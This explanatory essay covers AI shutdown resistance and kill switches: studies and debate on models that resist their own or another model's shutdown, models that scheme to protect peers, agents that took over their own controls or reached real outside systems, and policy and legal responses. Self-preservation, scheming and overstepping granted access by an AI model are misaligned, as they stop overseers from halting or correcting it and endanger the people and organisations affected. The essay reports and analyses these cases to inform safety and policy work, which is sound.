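In tests, some leading AI models have interfered with their own shutdown or another model's, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports one set of these tests, and *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes another team's.

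Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance to shutdown in tests like Schlatter and colleagues' to unclear instructions. The models were told to finish a task and to accept a shutdown, and they could not do both. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, even when told that a newer model would replace it. The researchers see the original behaviour as a sign that accidents can happen, but not as good evidence that models want to survive.

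A critic who replied to the post thought this missed the point. He argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would prevent them from finishing the task, as Omohundro's argument predicts. In his view, they complied with the clearer instruction because, for now, following instructions matters more to them. Developers can add an instruction against each bad behaviour they think of, but he doubted that this would work for long.

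Later evidence is also mixed. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that scheming to avoid shutdown almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But Dawn Song, who led the research on models that protect other models, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress it either. Her team doesn't know why the models protect each other, but role-playing is one possibility.

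*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that none of this shows that an agent would resist shutdown when continuing would lead to a catastrophe. Continuing did no harm in Schlatter and colleagues' tests, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from one of the 13 models. An agent can also prefer to continue and still stop when told, as Thorstad's dog does when it drops food it has found in the street. An agent that gives weight to what people want should take an urgent request to stop as evidence that something is wrong.

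Thorstad also warns that some remedies make agents less useful. One proposal trains an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. Suppose an agent could earn 1 point in a short run or 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long run, while an agent trained this way would choose each half the time and average 5.5 points.

Thorstad is right that these tests are weak evidence about catastrophes. But his argument is much less reassuring about an agent with a harmful goal, because it assumes the agent gives some weight to human wishes. Google DeepMind's remedy depends on someone telling the agent that shutdown takes priority, and a fraudster won't do that. Even an honest company should not rely on an emergency switch that works only if someone has worded a prompt well.

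### Why people may not use the switch in time

A kill switch is useless if nobody notices the problem. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic took longer to find some of its cases. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest from April. None of the incidents IST examined from that summer had real-time monitoring.

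The person who notices a problem may have no authority to act. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reports that experts are still working through the same questions. A company can settle these questions for its own systems by naming someone on every shift who may stop an agent without asking permission. OpenAI's new rule goes further by making a pause the default response to severe alerts.

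Shutting down an agent can also be expensive. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Suppose a shutdown costs a company £2 million and would prevent an attack that costs £100 million. The company should stop the agent whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2%. But at 2%, about 49 of every 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Those 49 would cost the company £98 million, and the employee who ordered them would probably lose the authority to order another before preventing an attack.

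A company can make this decision easier by making shutdown less disruptive, for example by keeping a simpler program or a manual procedure ready. It can also stop one agent or block one account before withdrawing a whole model. A broad shutdown might help the attacker. Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI to detect the July intrusion, so turning off every AI system would have disabled its defences too.

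The switch may also depend on the system it is supposed to stop. An agent can take over its own controls, as OpenAI's agents did, but such a switch can also fail without an attacker. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet, and the outage also broke many of the tools that engineers needed to repair it. Facebook and its other services were down for about six hours.

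Chemical plants reduce this risk by giving the safety system its own sensors and controls. The equivalent for AI would be a switch that cuts an agent's power or network connection and runs on equipment that no agent can log in to. The AI company would also have to practise using the switch, since one that nobody has tried may not work.

### When an AI is outside its developer's control

Once an agent has copied itself onto other people's computers, no single company can carry out the whole response. Somebody has to find the copies, cloud companies have to close accounts, banks have to block payments, and the owners of infected machines have to disconnect them. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises in which participants had to respond quickly to a loss of control at an AI laboratory. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models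 could do.

IST has since proposed a scale of warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental loss of control. IST rated the July intrusion and two other sets of incidents at level 2 because agents had reached real systems and several warning signs had appeared together. Such a scale could help with the problem of authority if governments and companies agreed beforehand what each level would allow them to do, but IST's levels do not authorize anyone to act.

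Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, considered much more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He looked at three ways to fight an AI that had spread around the world:

- Governments could shut down large parts of the internet. This would cut off hospitals, payments and the people coordinating the response, and it is hard to do because nobody controls the whole network. Copies on isolated computers would keep running.
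- They could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. This could destroy power grids and other essential equipment over huge areas, and another nuclear power might mistake it for an attack.
- They could release a specialised AI to hunt down the first one or compete with it for computers. That AI would have to spread widely too, so people might lose control of it as well.

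Vermeer concluded that none of these is a dependable solution. The first two would do so much damage that a government would have to be almost certain the AI was about to do something worse, and by then it might be too late. Preparing less drastic measures is a much better use of effort. For example, cloud companies could agree in advance on how to recognise a particular model on their machines and whose request to stop it they would accept.

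### What the law requires

California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to fully shut down any covered model they controlled. It did not cover copies outside the developer's control, which is the part of the problem nobody knows how to solve. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

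A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it does not require them to be able to shut their models down. Newsom returned to the idea two years after his veto. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, reports that he signed an executive order in September 2026 calling for an expert panel to develop new safety measures.

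The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that halts them in a safe state, but this duty has been postponed until at least December 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to tell providers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine those that refuse. This could take a hosted model out of service, but the Commission would have to investigate first, which would be too slow to stop an attack that doubles every 12 hours.

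At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. This is a promise to abandon a project rather than a way to stop a running agent, although some news reports called it a kill switch. OpenAI's rule on severe alerts is closer to a kill switch, but it covers only OpenAI's own systems, and the company can change it.

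Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a bill in the US Congress that would require AI companies to build in a way to shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in certain emergencies. The bill's sponsor, California Democrat Ted Lieu, says the country needs it to prevent "catastrophic harm". The bill would settle who has authority over a hosted model, but an order to a developer would not stop an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

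The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The objection in the article's full headline is that a British switch would not protect the country from superintelligent AI built in the United States. That is true of switches that withdraw a model from service, because Britain cannot turn off a model running in an American data centre. But British banks could still freeze an agent's money, and British companies could revoke its access to their systems.
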